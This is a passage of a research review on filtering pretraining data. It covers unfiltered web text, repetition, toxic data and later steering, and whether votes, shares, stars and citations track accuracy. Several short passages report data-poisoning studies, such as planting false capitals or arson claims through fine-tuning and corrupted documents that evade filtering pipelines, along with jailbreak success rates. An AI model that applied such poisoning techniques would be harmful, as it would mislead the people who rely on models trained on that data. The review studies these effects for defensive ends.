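In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, published in May 2026, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto took this reasoning to its limit and asked whether a developer with enough computing power needs a filter at all. They define the value of a dataset $D$ as the lowest loss that any model can reach by training on it:

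$$\mathcal{L}^\star(D)=\min_{M,N}\ \ell(\mathcal{A}(D,M,N))$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the training procedure, $M$ the number of parameters, $N$ the number of training steps and $\ell$ the loss on separate test text. Most comparisons of filters, including *DataComp-LM*, instead fix the model and the training budget, which favours data that models learn from quickly.

Nobody could run this test on all of Common Crawl, so they drew random samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens and treated each as if it were the whole web. Their models had between 15 million and 7 billion parameters. On the smallest sample, they compared the unfiltered text with five filtered versions, each from a stage of the pipeline that produced DCLM-Baseline.

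| Filter | What it keeps | Share of pool | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop words | Pages with at least two very common English words, such as "the" | 50.4% | 338 million |
| Repetition | Pages without too many repeated lines or phrases | 45.3% | 304 million |
| English | Pages that a classifier identifies as English | 28.2% | 189 million |
| RefinedWeb | Pages that pass all three filters and several similar rules | 13% | 87 million |
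| DCLM-Baseline | The best RefinedWeb pages by fastText score, without duplicates | 2.1% | 14 million |

The 15-million-parameter model trained on the full pool showed no sign of catching up with those trained on data from the four looser filters, even after 100 billion training tokens. At 330 million parameters or more, models trained on the full pool overtook those trained with any of the five filters after enough steps, and larger models did so sooner. The lowest loss, 3.37, came from a 1-billion-parameter model trained without a filter.

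The model that best predicted the test text had trained on a pool of which less than a third passed the English filter. The test text was tidy English from two cleaned web datasets, FineWeb-Edu and C4, and from Cosmopedia, a collection of synthetic articles, so it should have favoured models trained on filtered data.

DCLM-Baseline was at a disadvantage because 14 million tokens is very little for a model with hundreds of millions of parameters. Mohri and colleagues therefore increased it to 100 million tokens, more than RefinedWeb had. The full pool and the looser filters still produced better results than DCLM-Baseline once the model was large enough and had trained for long enough.

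They then deliberately made the pool worse, in one test by adding documents made of random strings, drawn from 10,000 invented words of three to eight letters, and in another by adding real web pages with the words in random order. The small model did worse in both cases. Larger models did almost as well with the random strings as without them, and they did better with the shuffled pages. At 330 million parameters, adding shuffled text equal to several times the original pool lowered the loss after about 11 billion training tokens. Only the most extreme mixture, with eight shuffled documents for every intact one, still had a higher loss than the original pool when training stopped at 100 billion tokens. Shuffled text still carries some information, since a shuffled sentence about the capital of France puts "France" near "Paris".

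The larger the pool, the more training the unfiltered text needs to overtake RefinedWeb. For models with 1 billion parameters, it did so after about one pass over the 670-million-token pool, three passes over a 2-billion-token pool and ten over a 10-billion-token pool. For models with 80 million parameters, it never overtook RefinedWeb on the largest pool. To estimate the crossing point for the full 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues fitted one trend that assumed 600 training tokens per parameter and another that assumed four passes over the pool. Both put it near $10^{30}$ floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic arithmetic steps of training. That is about 2,000 times their figure for the largest known training runs and ten times a forecast they cite for 2030.

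This projection is much less certain than the experimental results. It extends a trend across a 24,000-fold increase in pool size, and it covers RefinedWeb but not DCLM-Baseline. The two trends also imply very different models at $10^{30}$ operations. At 600 tokens per parameter, the model would have about 17 trillion parameters and make 42 passes over the pool. With four passes, it would need around 170 trillion parameters. Even much smaller versions of the "unlimited compute" setting are impractical today. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) estimates that a model with 70 billion parameters could need more than 20 years of training to get nearly all the benefit it can from 10 trillion unique tokens.

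### Why junk does little harm to a large model

Mohri and colleagues explain their result with a simple model, a linear map of limited rank. The rank is the number of independent patterns the map can store. The training data mixes several tasks, some useful and some junk. Their inputs do not overlap, so the input alone is enough to identify an example's task.

If the map's rank is at least as large as the number of tasks, the map can store every task without interference, so junk does not displace anything useful. If the rank is too small, the lowest-error map stores the patterns that account for most of the error. How much a pattern accounts for depends on how strong it is and how often it occurs, so plentiful junk can displace a rarer but more useful task. The proof assumes unlimited data and a linear model, so it makes the experimental results plausible but does not show that large language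 models work this way.

The assumption about separate inputs matters most. A large model can recognize a document of random strings within a word or two and then treat it differently from ordinary prose. It has no such clue at the first token, where the model trained with shuffled pages lost its advantage. A false sentence also gives no clue. For example, "The capital of France is Copenhagen" begins the same way as the true sentence, so the model has to divide its probability between the two endings.

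### False text that looks sound

Mohri and colleagues accept this limit. They expect a model that reads enough false statements in normal prose to learn them, and they work out when a filter would help. Suppose that a fraction $c$ of the training examples relevant to a question give the right answer. A filter keeps a fraction $b$ of the right examples and a fraction $a$ of the wrong ones. In their simplified model, the probability of a right answer changes from $c$ to

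$$c'=\frac{c}{c+(1-c)\,a/b}$$

If 30% of the relevant pages are right and the filter keeps a tenth of both the right and the wrong pages, $c'$ is still 30%, even though the filter has removed 90% of the relevant pages. If it keeps a tenth of the right pages and a twentieth of the wrong ones, $c'$ rises to 46%. Gururangan and colleagues found that their version of the GPT-3 filter gives reliable and unreliable news sites almost the same scores. The ratio $a/b$ for such a filter is close to one, so moving its threshold would do very little to reduce the share of false news. A very strict filter may also remove nearly all the pages that contain the right answer.

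They base their view that false text does little damage overall on a small keyword study. They took questions from four subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, searched Common Crawl for pages with matching keywords, and asked GPT-5 mini whether each page supported or contradicted the correct answer. In astronomy, an average of 2.03 pages supported it and 0.14 contradicted it. The figures were 2.67 and 0.17 for college biology, 2.80 and 0.23 for medical genetics, and 5.89 and 0.00 for world religions. Most other pages were off topic or took no position.

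In the study, web pages that mentioned a rare technical term and took a position on an exam question were usually right, though between 6% and 8% of them were wrong in the three science subjects. The choice of subjects also favours accuracy, because Mohri and colleagues looked for topics with very rare keywords, and people who write about a particular gene tend to know something about it. Vaccines, diets, crime and elections attract far more writing by people who know little about them. Most pages can also be wrong on individual questions even when the average is good. The study therefore offers little evidence about popular misconceptions. Mohri and colleagues call it "very brief" and acknowledge that models trained on the full pool may learn some inaccuracies.

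Prediction loss is a poor way to detect such errors. In a 500-token article with one wrong name, the error affects perhaps one or two tokens, and the rest may be excellent training data. Training on a dataset could therefore lower a model's average loss while teaching it many false facts. Mohri and colleagues also ran three question-answering benchmarks and saw roughly the same trends as with loss, but the results were noisy, and none of the three tests popular misconceptions.

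Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, tested for the expected harm. They gave eight existing models further training that included 1,000 false statements about each of several capitals, for example that Berlin is the capital of France. In direct tests, the models then preferred the false capital in 95.8% to 100% of cases. They also trained a model on Facebook posts that exaggerated the number of arson arrests during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. That model asserted arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers about the fires, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected versions of the same posts. These results confirm that well-formed false text does harm of a kind that random strings do not, although the training was far more concentrated than anything in a random web crawl, where true statements would compete with the false ones.

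Making the usual filters stricter would not solve this. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) reports that deliberately corrupted documents from published attacks pass copies of standard filtering pipelines at nearly the same rate as their clean counterparts.

### Strict filters with repeated text

The best evidence for strict filters comes from training runs limited more by computing power than by text. In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) compared ten passes over DCLM-Baseline with a single pass over RefinedWeb, which contains DCLM-Baseline and is ten times larger. The stricter dataset gave better results at several compute budgets, but only after they increased weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero and so discourages memorisation. For a model with 12.6 billion parameters, doubling weight decay raised the CORE benchmark score after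 ten passes from 48.9 to 52.3. Training on the same number of tokens without repetition gave 55.0, so repetition still lowered the score.

This finding is compatible with Mohri and colleagues' result, because Fang and colleagues compared a strict filter with a looser one, not with the raw web, and their models read the looser dataset only once. They warn that their conclusion may reverse when text is much scarcer than computing power, because a few passes over the looser dataset, RefinedWeb, could then beat a great many over the stricter DCLM-Baseline. When they measured prediction loss, heavy repetition did about as much harm with the better datasets as with the others they tested.

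Text runs short sooner in languages other than English. Aynetdinov, Haller and Akbik (2026), in *Repetition over Diversity*, started with 496 million German web documents and kept the 5% that three classifiers rated coherent, informative and educational, which left 28 billion tokens. They trained models with 350 million parameters on 100 billion tokens, making either 3.6 passes over the strict selection or one pass over randomly chosen pages. Models trained on the strict selection averaged 39.2 on six benchmarks, and those trained on random pages averaged 34.4. With 1 billion parameters, the gap was slightly wider, at 5.1 points.

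The strict selection still gave better results when they doubled the budget, so that the smaller model made 7.2 passes over it while the competing model continued to train on new pages. Using the strict selection throughout also worked better than starting with random pages and finishing with the strict selection. After both models were trained further on instructions and answers, language model judges marked 19.7% of responses as correct for the model trained on the strict selection, against 11.2% for the one trained on random pages.

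In one comparison by Aynetdinov and colleagues, models trained for 4.8 passes over 21 billion tokens selected by another team scored 33.1, lower than models trained on random pages. They attribute the low score to the weaker models that the other team used to rate documents. Their own experiments cover models of up to 1 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens, and even at the larger token budget they never ran out of random pages. Their results therefore provide little evidence about what a developer with enough compute to train on the whole German web several times should do.

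Other experiments show that a filter can be too strict. In *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, Jha, Li and colleagues (2026) compared one pass over raw web text with 32 passes over DCLM-Baseline, roughly the number needed to make up for the text the filter removes. With 80 million active parameters, training on the raw text worked better, and they expect a moderate filter to beat both. They also found that mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, tolerate less repetition. Conventional models of this size tolerated about eight passes, but repetition began to hurt mixture-of-experts models at four, and by 32 they had fallen behind the conventional ones. Many of the largest current models use the mixture-of-experts design, so results from conventional models probably overstate how many times those models can reuse text.

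A developer can ease the tradeoff between quality and quantity by repeating the best text and mixing in new, less selective text. In more than 2,000 training runs, Sedova and colleagues found that scarce material in such a mixture could be repeated 15 to 20 times. In their test of quality thresholds, the top 5% of documents worked best in short runs, but the top 10% worked better from about 5 billion training tokens. By 30 billion tokens, training on the top 10% gave a loss of 2.33, compared with 2.80 for the top 1%, which had been repeated far more often. The loss was measured on the filter's own reference set, so the strictest selection did worse even on the text it most resembled.

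Larger models learned more from the scarce text in these runs but also overfitted sooner, so their best number of repeats was lower. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) finds that model size has only a mild effect on this number and that the predictability of the repeated text has a much stronger one, with more predictable text tolerating more repeats.

A strict filter can also do damage without any repetition, by making the text too uniform. In *AutoData*, Meng, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) used a version of the DCLM-Baseline classifier to select 2.6% of ClimbMix, an already filtered corpus of 400 billion tokens. They never trained a model on the same document twice. A model with 1.3 billion parameters scored 24.7 on CORE when trained on this selection and 26.1 when trained on randomly chosen documents. The filtered selection also gave a higher prediction loss, although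 that comparison favours random selection because the test text came from the same corpus. The best recipe in their search, which filled half of its selection with random documents, scored 27.3.

Fang and colleagues got the opposite result from a second round of filtering. They chose documents from DCLM-Baseline that ranked highly on both the fastText score and the number of near-copies on the web. This selection gave a CORE score of 46.1, compared with 44.4 for a random one. A second filter can evidently help when it adds new information, but reapplying much the same classifier may mainly remove variety.

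### Toxic text that helps later correction

Developers often filter out toxic text, such as insults and slurs, because they worry that the model will imitate it. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether including such text might make a model easier to correct after pretraining. They trained 1-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. These posts made up between 0% and 25% of each model's training data.

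As expected, the models produced more toxic text without correction. But they also formed a clearer internal representation of toxicity. Simple classifiers using the models' internal activity distinguished toxic from harmless text more accurately, which makes steering easier. Steering means finding the direction in that activity that corresponds to toxicity and pushing the model away from it as it generates text. The table gives automatic toxicity ratings from 0 to 100 for responses to one set of prompts, and lower is better.

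| Correction after pretraining | Clean text only | With 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on good answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Every correction worked better on the model that had seen toxic text. For steering, the benefit was greatest when about 10% of the training data was toxic, and it shrank beyond that. Strong steering raised the model's loss on ordinary text from 2.62 to 3.23, but weak steering raised it only to 2.65. With strong steering, prompts designed to extract harmful answers succeeded 38.5% of the time on the model trained on 4chan posts, compared with 46% on the clean model.

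These are small models, and the best proportion could easily differ in larger ones. *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (2025) cites a 2021 estimate that 2 to 6% of Common Crawl pages contain hate speech, so ordinary web text may already supply a fair amount. The benefit also depends on the later correction, because a developer who released the base model without it would only have made the model more abusive.

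*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion about text on AI systems. Adding documents in which AI systems behave well improved a model's behaviour more than only removing discussion of AI systems that behave badly. The paper suggests that filtering out especially harmful examples may still be worthwhile.

Extending the argument from toxic text to false text would be risky. Toxicity shows in the wording, so a model can learn to recognise it as one feature and a developer can suppress that feature. False claims about vaccines, capitals and arson have no wording in common. Marking unreliable text by its source might give the model a shared feature to learn, but leaving the text in the corpus unmarked does not.

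### Choosing a threshold

A reasonable rule is to start with the strictest filter that has won in small tests, then loosen it until the training run makes no more than about four passes over the remaining text. In the notation used earlier, the filter should keep at least a fraction $f=T/(4P)$ of the pool. For a run of 40 trillion tokens and a pool of 240 trillion, that is about 4.2%, or 10 trillion tokens, compared with the 3.8 trillion in DCLM-Baseline.

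The limit of four passes is cautious for conventional models, which can manage about ten with more weight decay. It may be too generous for mixture-of-experts models, and too strict for a small, high-quality part of a mixture when the rest of the data is new. A developer with the resources for a series of small runs can estimate the limit instead of assuming it. In *InfoLaw*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fitted a formula based on data quality and repetition that predicted the loss of runs with up to 7 billion parameters and 425 billion tokens to within 1%. Removing the filter makes sense only when a large model can train on the entire pool many times, which is possible for a small collection but not yet for the whole web.

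The rule also assumes that the filter ranks data well and that the aim is a low loss or a high benchmark score. The failed German selection shows that the first assumption can be wrong. The rule does not protect against popular errors.

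## Does popularity track accuracy?

Vote counts are free, and developers who cannot check the facts in millions of pages may hope that readers have already done so. Reddit votes helped choose the reference sets for GPT-3's filter and the best classifier in *DataComp-LM*. The worry is that people vote for and share what appeals to them, and that what appeals to them is sometimes wrong. Selecting by votes would then raise the share of appealing errors in the data, and a model trained on that data would learn them.

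Researchers have used news sites, programming forums and scientific papers to test the claims about people. The effect on the data can be calculated, but only experiments with trained models can show whether models then learn the errors.

### The arithmetic of selecting by votes

Write $c=1$ for a correct item and $c=0$ for a wrong one, and let $r$ be the item's popularity, such as its number of votes. The share of correct items in the original data is the average $E[c]$. If a developer weights each item by its popularity, the share becomes

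$$\frac{E[rc]}{E[r]}=E[c]+\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(r,c)}{E[r]}$$

The covariance, $\mathrm{Cov}(r,c)=E[rc]-E[r]E[c]$, is positive if correct items are more popular than wrong ones on average, and negative if they are less popular. Dividing it by the average popularity removes the units, so doubling every vote count does not change the result.

Suppose people on a health forum answer a question about treating a burn. Half the answers are correct but plain, 30% recommend a charming folk remedy that doesn't work, and the remaining 20% are wrong and so dull that nobody votes for them.

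| Type of answer | Share of the data | Popularity | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain and correct | 50% | 1 | 35.7% |
| Appealing and wrong | 30% | 3 | 64.3% |
| Dull and wrong | 20% | 0 | 0% |

The average popularity is $0.5\times1+0.3\times3=1.4$, and the covariance is $0.5-1.4\times0.5=-0.2$. Accuracy therefore changes by $-0.2/1.4$, or about $-14.3$ percentage points, from 50% to 35.7%.

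Popularity can also help, even with the same readers and tastes. If only 5% of the answers recommend the folk remedy and 45% are dull and wrong, the average popularity is 0.65, the covariance is $+0.175$, and weighting by votes raises accuracy from 50% to 76.9%. The result depends on the kind of errors in the data as well as on how people vote, because votes are effective against gibberish but not against popular myths.

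The formula also covers filters, with $r$ equal to one for items the filter keeps and zero for the rest. In the table's example, dropping only the answers with no votes raises accuracy to 62.5%, but keeping only the answers with a popularity of 3 leaves only the folk remedy. Whether filtering by votes improves or ruins a dataset can therefore depend on the threshold.

### Luck and visibility

Some items get votes because they already have votes. In *Social influence bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor tested this on a news site where users rate one another's comments. The experiment lasted five months and covered 101,281 comments, according to MIT News. The researchers randomly gave some comments a first up-vote and others a first down-vote, and left the rest alone. The votes had to be random because a comment with a high early rating might simply be good, as Taylor (2013) explains in *Science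 paper on Social Influence Bias*. The next person to see a comment with the extra up-vote was 32% more likely to up-vote it, and its final rating was 25% higher on average. Users tended to correct the false down-votes, and these had little lasting effect overall.

Position on the page has an even larger effect. In *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators*, Stoddard (2015) studied Hacker News, a site where users vote on links about technology. He selected articles that entered the main ranking with exactly three votes within half an hour of submission. Which page they landed on depended on the other articles competing at that moment. Articles that started on the first page finished with a median score of 35, compared with 5 for the second page and 4 for the third.

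Luck of this kind makes votes less informative, but it doesn't favour errors. If chance multiplies an item's votes by a factor unrelated to its correctness, the covariance and the average popularity grow in proportion, so the expected accuracy of a dataset weighted by votes stays the same. Chance does change how items rank, which makes a filter based on votes less effective. Herding could favour errors if it were strongest on the subjects where errors are most common. In the experiment with random votes, herding occurred on politics, business, and culture and society, but not on economics or information technology.

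Stoddard also tried to remove the effects of visibility. He recorded votes on Hacker News and several Reddit communities every ten minutes for about two weeks, and fitted a model in which the votes that article $i$ receives in an interval follow

$$v_i^t\sim\text{Poisson}\left(\exp\{q_i+p_i^t+\beta_{\text{age}}\,\text{age}_i^t+\beta_{\text{score}}\log S_i^t\}\right)$$

Here $p_i^t$ is the effect of the article's position, $S_i^t$ is the score that users can already see, and $q_i$ is the article's own ability to attract votes, apart from those two influences. He used $q_i$ to estimate the score each article would have received if the same number of people had seen each one. This estimate had a rank correlation with the actual score of 0.80 on Hacker News and between 0.54 and 0.75 on the Reddit communities, and mediocre articles rarely reached the top.

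These figures apply only to articles that attracted some attention. Of about 5,000 articles submitted to Hacker News during the study, only 1,500 entered the main ranking. *The anatomy of Reddit* (2018), a review of research on the site, cites an estimate that users overlooked 52% of the most popular links the first time they were submitted, so a link with no votes may just have been unlucky.

Stoddard's result suggests that votes are not mostly chance. But he defines quality as the votes an article would get with equal exposure, which measures appeal. A high correlation between votes and appeal strengthens the first claim in the argument against using votes, but it doesn't show whether appealing articles are true.

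### The style that earns votes

Reddit users also reward particular ways of writing. In *The Language of Approval*, Goyal, Lambert and Chandrasekharan (2026) drew on 11 million posts from 100 Reddit communities to compare high-scoring posts with low-scoring ones from the same community and day. They adjusted for the author's record and the time of posting. Posts framed as broad prompts for discussion, rather than narrow requests for help, had about 43% higher odds of a high score. In a sample with one high-scoring post for every three low-scoring ones, that would raise such a post's chance of a high score from 25% to about 32%. More readable posts had about 40% higher odds, while posts full of questions had about 30% lower odds and tentatively worded posts also had lower odds.

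The penalty for tentative language could plausibly make a less accurate answer more popular. "It depends on your age, and the trials disagree" may be the most accurate answer to a medical question, but a confident answer is likely to score higher. But the study did not measure accuracy, and Goyal and his co-authors treat a high score as a sign of approval, not a guarantee that a post is right. Their estimates assume that no unmeasured property of a post, such as how interesting its subject is, affects both its wording and its score.

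A search tool can add a second round of selection. Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026), in *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, submitted 10,000 questions three times each to Reddit Answers, the site's AI search feature, which summarises users' comments. The feature strongly favoured comments that were already prominent. It was also more likely to use formal, directive comments than accounts of personal experience, and its summaries removed much of the remaining first-person language. A comment that became prominent through an early vote can therefore end up in an answer that looks like the whole community's view. Again, nobody checked whether the chosen comments were more accurate than the rest.

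### True and false news

The best-known evidence that people prefer falsehoods comes from Twitter. *The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018) traced about 126,000 cascades from 2006 to 2017, each an original post and its retweets. Six fact-checking organisations had investigated the claims in these cascades, and their verdicts agreed at least 95% of the time. Falsehoods were 70% more likely to be retweeted than true claims, even when the study adjusted for the original poster's followers, activity and account age. True claims took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people.

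The people who spread false claims had fewer followers on average, so a larger audience doesn't explain the gap. Vosoughi and his colleagues suggest novelty as a reason. They found that false rumours differed more than true ones from the tweets users had seen in the previous 60 days. Replies to false rumours also expressed more surprise and disgust. The study cannot establish that novelty caused the retweets, but the explanation makes sense, because people can make an invented claim as surprising as they like, while most true statements about familiar subjects are already known.

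A later reanalysis changed the interpretation of this result without overturning it. In *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size* (2021), Jonas Juul and Johan Ugander studied the shape of cascades, such as whether a story spreads through one large broadcast or through long chains of friends. Stanford News (2021) reports that when they matched true and false stories that had reached the same number of people, the shapes were impossible to tell apart. False stories seem to spread in the same way as true ones but to be more infectious. A developer who uses share counts cares about infectiousness, not shape, so the reanalysis does not remove the concern about relying on those counts.

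The answer depends on which posts are studied. Drolsbach and Pröllochs (2022), in *Diffusion of Community Fact-Checked Misinformation on Twitter*, studied 15,256 tweets that volunteers had checked in Birdwatch, a pilot programme that Twitter later renamed Community Notes. Misleading tweets received about 37% fewer retweets than the others, after adjustment for followers and similar factors. *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (2023) reports the same pattern for retweets and likes after the programme expanded.

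These results would have opposite effects on a dataset weighted by retweets. Suppose the dataset starts with equal numbers of true and false posts. If false posts get 1.7 times as many retweets as true ones, as the earlier study roughly implies, the weighted share of true posts falls to 37%. If false posts get 37% fewer retweets than true ones, that share rises to 61%.

Neither sample represents Twitter as a whole. Professional fact-checkers choose rumours that seem important or worrying, and the Birdwatch volunteers often chose posts from influential accounts. The volunteers marked 94% of the tweets as misleading, which left a comparison group of only 872. Those tweets are unlikely to be typical true posts, because somebody had taken the trouble to defend them. Vosoughi and his co-authors handled the selection problem better. They had three students investigate 13,240 cascades that no fact-checking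 organisation had covered, and falsehoods again spread further. They also mention an earlier study of about 4,000 rumours on Facebook, in which true rumours got more shares each. The evidence supports the claim that false rumours can be more popular than true ones, but not that they usually are.

*Believability and Harmfulness Shape the Virality of Misleading Social Media Posts* (2023) uses data from the same pilot programme and reports that misleading posts spread more widely if they were easy to believe, and less widely if they seemed harmful. Selecting posts by shares might therefore remove obvious nonsense and dangerous advice while keeping the errors that readers are least likely to notice.

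### Votes for insecure code

Popularity has a better chance of tracking accuracy on programming forums, because voters have relevant skills and can try the answers. In *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?*, Chen, Fischer and colleagues (2019) examined answers about Java security on Stack Overflow, a large question-and-answer site for programmers. They looked for code that appeared more than once on the site and judged it against fixed criteria, such as whether it used a broken encryption method. They classified 785 answers as secure and 644 as insecure.

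Insecure answers had an average score of 14, compared with 5 for secure ones. Weighting these answers by score would cut the secure share from 55% to about 30%. However, a test that compares ranks instead of averages found no difference ($p=0.97$). A randomly chosen insecure answer is about as likely to score above a secure one as below it, so the gap in averages probably comes from a few very popular insecure answers. If so, a filter with a moderate score threshold would barely change the balance, but keeping only the top answers would favour insecure code, as weighting would.

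Other marks of approval were not much better guides to security. The asker can accept one answer as the best, and 45% of accepted answers were insecure, the same share as in the whole sample. Users at the site's highest reputation level did somewhat better, with 34% of their answers insecure. Chen and colleagues suggest that many of these users earned their reputation on other subjects.

Insecure code can be attractive because it gets rid of an error with little work. In a common example, a programmer's app won't connect to a server because it cannot verify the server's security certificate. A short piece of code that makes the app trust every certificate removes the error message, but it also removes the protection against impostors, and nothing on the screen shows this. The secure solution is longer and harder to set up. Among 32 near-identical copies of the insecure code, only one came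 with a warning from its author against using it in a finished product, and six others had comments that mentioned the problem.

Age also explains part of the pattern. Insecure answers were slightly older, so they had more time to collect votes, and some recommended methods that experts considered acceptable when the answers were posted. Voters may have been right at the time, but their votes still counted after the advice became dangerous. Cumulative counts generally have this problem because they rarely fall when the facts change.

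### Citations of findings that fail to replicate

Citation counts measure a paper's popularity among scientists, who are about as qualified as anyone to judge work in their own field. *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021) compared citations of 80 papers using the results of three projects that had repeated published experiments in psychology, economics and the social sciences. Papers whose findings failed to replicate had 153 more citations on average than those whose findings replicated, or about 16 more per year. Only 12% of the citations made after a failed replication acknowledged it.

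These figures call for caution, because the press release reported a difference of 153 citations as "153 times more", as Gelman (2024) points out in a blog post. He also objects to classing papers as replicable or nonreplicable by whether a single repeat passed a statistical threshold.

Raff (2022), in *Does the Market of Citations Reward Reproducible Work?*, challenges the finding. The original analysis used a Poisson model, which assumes that the variance of citation counts equals their mean. In the data Raff obtained, the mean was 438 and the variance was about 505,000. He ran six versions of the analysis, and none showed more citations for papers that failed to replicate. He then built a model that allows citation rates to differ between fields and over time. It showed no relationship between replication and citations in psychology, economics or social science, but in medicine, replicable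 papers had more citations. Reproducible work also had more citations in a separate set of machine learning papers, many of which he had chosen out of personal interest.

The two analyses cover slightly different papers, because Raff could not reconstruct the original sample of 80 and used 139 instead. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy also used robust standard errors, which partly deal with the excess variance. Still, a result that disappears under reasonable changes of method is weak evidence that unreliable findings are cited more. It seems more likely that citations are a poor guide to reliability in these fields. *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science*, a 2020 paper on how replication should work, likewise states that citations do not predict replicability. *A memory-theoretic account of citation propagation* describes a study in which chemists picked the most significant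 articles from an issue of a leading journal. Their choices correlated at only 0.19 with the articles' citations 13 years later.

Citations are a more useful sign of reliability in some fields than in others. In systems biology, papers with reproducible models had about 30% more citations than other papers from 2013 to 2020, according to *Bayesian estimation reveals that reproducible models in Systems Biology get more citations*. This may be because researchers in such fields often build directly on a published model or program and soon discover if it doesn't work.

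Citation counts also respond to corrections, though slowly. Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, followed 228 papers that had failed to replicate and estimated that their citations fell by 14% on average afterwards. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy found no significant change in their smaller sample. A famous but doubtful paper whose citations fell by 14% would still be cited much more than most sound papers.

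### When votes are informative

How well popularity tracks accuracy depends heavily on what voters are asked. Before the replication projects ran their experiments, researchers bet on which findings would hold up, and their bets predicted the results well. The papers they doubted tended to have more citations in Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's data. Scientists evidently could judge reliability, but they don't have to use that judgment when they cite a paper, whereas a bet pays only if the prediction is right. Drolsbach and Pröllochs cite experiments in which fairly small groups of ordinary people came close to professional fact-checkers when asked to judge the accuracy of social media posts. A count of "accurate" ratings may therefore be a much better guide to accuracy than a count of likes from the same people.

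Voters must also be able to notice errors. Votes should track correctness fairly well when readers can see the failure, as when a program crashes or a cake fails to rise, but less well when they can't, as with a security hole or the long-term effect of a diet. Adding voters helps only if their errors tend to cancel out, and errors from a shared misconception don't. The same problem arises when the votes are a model's own answers. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, found that rewarding an image-recognition model for agreeing with the majority of its answers often reinforced its most frequent mistakes.

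To remove some of the other distortions, developers should compare an answer from 2011 with answers from around the same time, and ideally with other answers to the same question, so that a popular subject doesn't count as a sign of quality. Platforms could reduce herding by hiding the score until people have voted, and records of how many people saw each item would let developers calculate votes per view. None of these adjustments helps if readers prefer the wrong answer.

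A developer can measure whether popular items are more accurate by checking a random sample against reliable sources. With 200 items that a vote filter would keep and 200 that it would drop, the margin of error on the difference in accuracy would be at most about 10 percentage points. The developer has to divide the two groups at the threshold they plan to use, because votes that identify nonsense near the bottom of the ranking may still favour errors near the top. They should also test each subject separately, since a good result for recipes or debugging would be weak evidence about medicine or politics.

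## Models trained on popular content

Even if popular text is no more accurate than other text, a model trained on it might learn mainly its style, or might benefit from training on less spam. Developers have used votes, stars and links to choose training data since at least 2019. In a few cases they also trained a comparable model without the popularity filter, which makes the filter's effect measurable.

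### Votes, stars and links

OpenAI trained GPT-2, released in 2019, on WebText, a collection of web pages linked from Reddit posts with at least 3 karma (roughly upvotes minus downvotes). This rule let OpenAI use readers' reactions instead of paying people to review pages. The low threshold removes links that almost nobody liked, including much of the spam, but treats modestly and hugely popular pages the same. OpenAI didn't publish a matching model trained on links with less karma, so GPT-2's success doesn't show how much the votes helped.

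Programmers on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, can star a project to bookmark it or show approval. Ben Allal, Li and colleagues (2023) tested in *SantaCoder* whether stars identify good training data. They trained models with 1.1 billion parameters on 118 billion tokens of Java, JavaScript and Python. One model was trained on all the files that passed basic cleaning, and another only on files from projects with at least five stars. On two benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, the models wrote short functions, which were checked with hidden tests. On a third benchmark, they filled in a missing line.

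| Language | HumanEval, all files → starred | MBPP, all files → starred | Missing line, all files → starred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 35% → 30% | 54% → 49% | 64% → 54% |
| JavaScript | 33% → 30% | 64% → 59% | 61% → 57% |
| Python | 36% → 31% | 67% → 63% | 42% → 37% |

The figures for the first two benchmarks are the share of problems that a model can solve within 100 attempts. The model trained on starred projects also did worse with a single attempt. It improved only at describing Python functions in words, where its score rose from 17.67 to 18.04. Ben Allal and colleagues suggest that it improved there because Python made up a larger share of the starred files.

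This is unusually direct evidence about correctness, because the tests run the code, but it doesn't show that starred projects contain more bugs. The filter removed nearly 70% of the data, so the model trained on the remaining files perhaps four or five times. Ben Allal and colleagues don't think the smaller dataset explains the whole result, because the HumanEval scores separated early in training, before the model had repeated much text. A loss of variety, which they did not test, could be part of the explanation. Starred projects are often large tools and frameworks, while the benchmarks require small, self-contained functions that resemble programming exercises, which people rarely star.

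In the same experiment, removing more near-duplicate files and requiring a minimum share of comments each led to small gains on most of the function-writing tests, so filtering in general wasn't the problem either. The final SantaCoder model was trained on data filtered in these two ways, without regard to stars.

Links to a page are another measure of its popularity. PageRank, the method behind Google's original search engine, gives a page a high score if many other high-scoring pages link to it. In *DataComp-LM*, keeping only the top 20% of pages by PageRank led to a CORE score of 26.1, compared with 27.5 without the filter. The 1.4-point gap could be due to chance, but the result gives no reason to use links as a quality signal. The project's best filter used a classifier trained on upvoted Reddit explanations, but it selected web pages by their wording, regardless of their popularity.

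### Popular posts compared with ignored ones

Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, tested popularity more deliberately. They measured the popularity of Twitter/X posts by their number of interactions, such as likes and reposts. One dataset contained popular short posts (more than 500 interactions and fewer than 30 tokens), and the other contained ignored long posts (no interactions and more than 100 tokens). Each had about 1.2 million tokens, or roughly nine or ten novels' worth of text.

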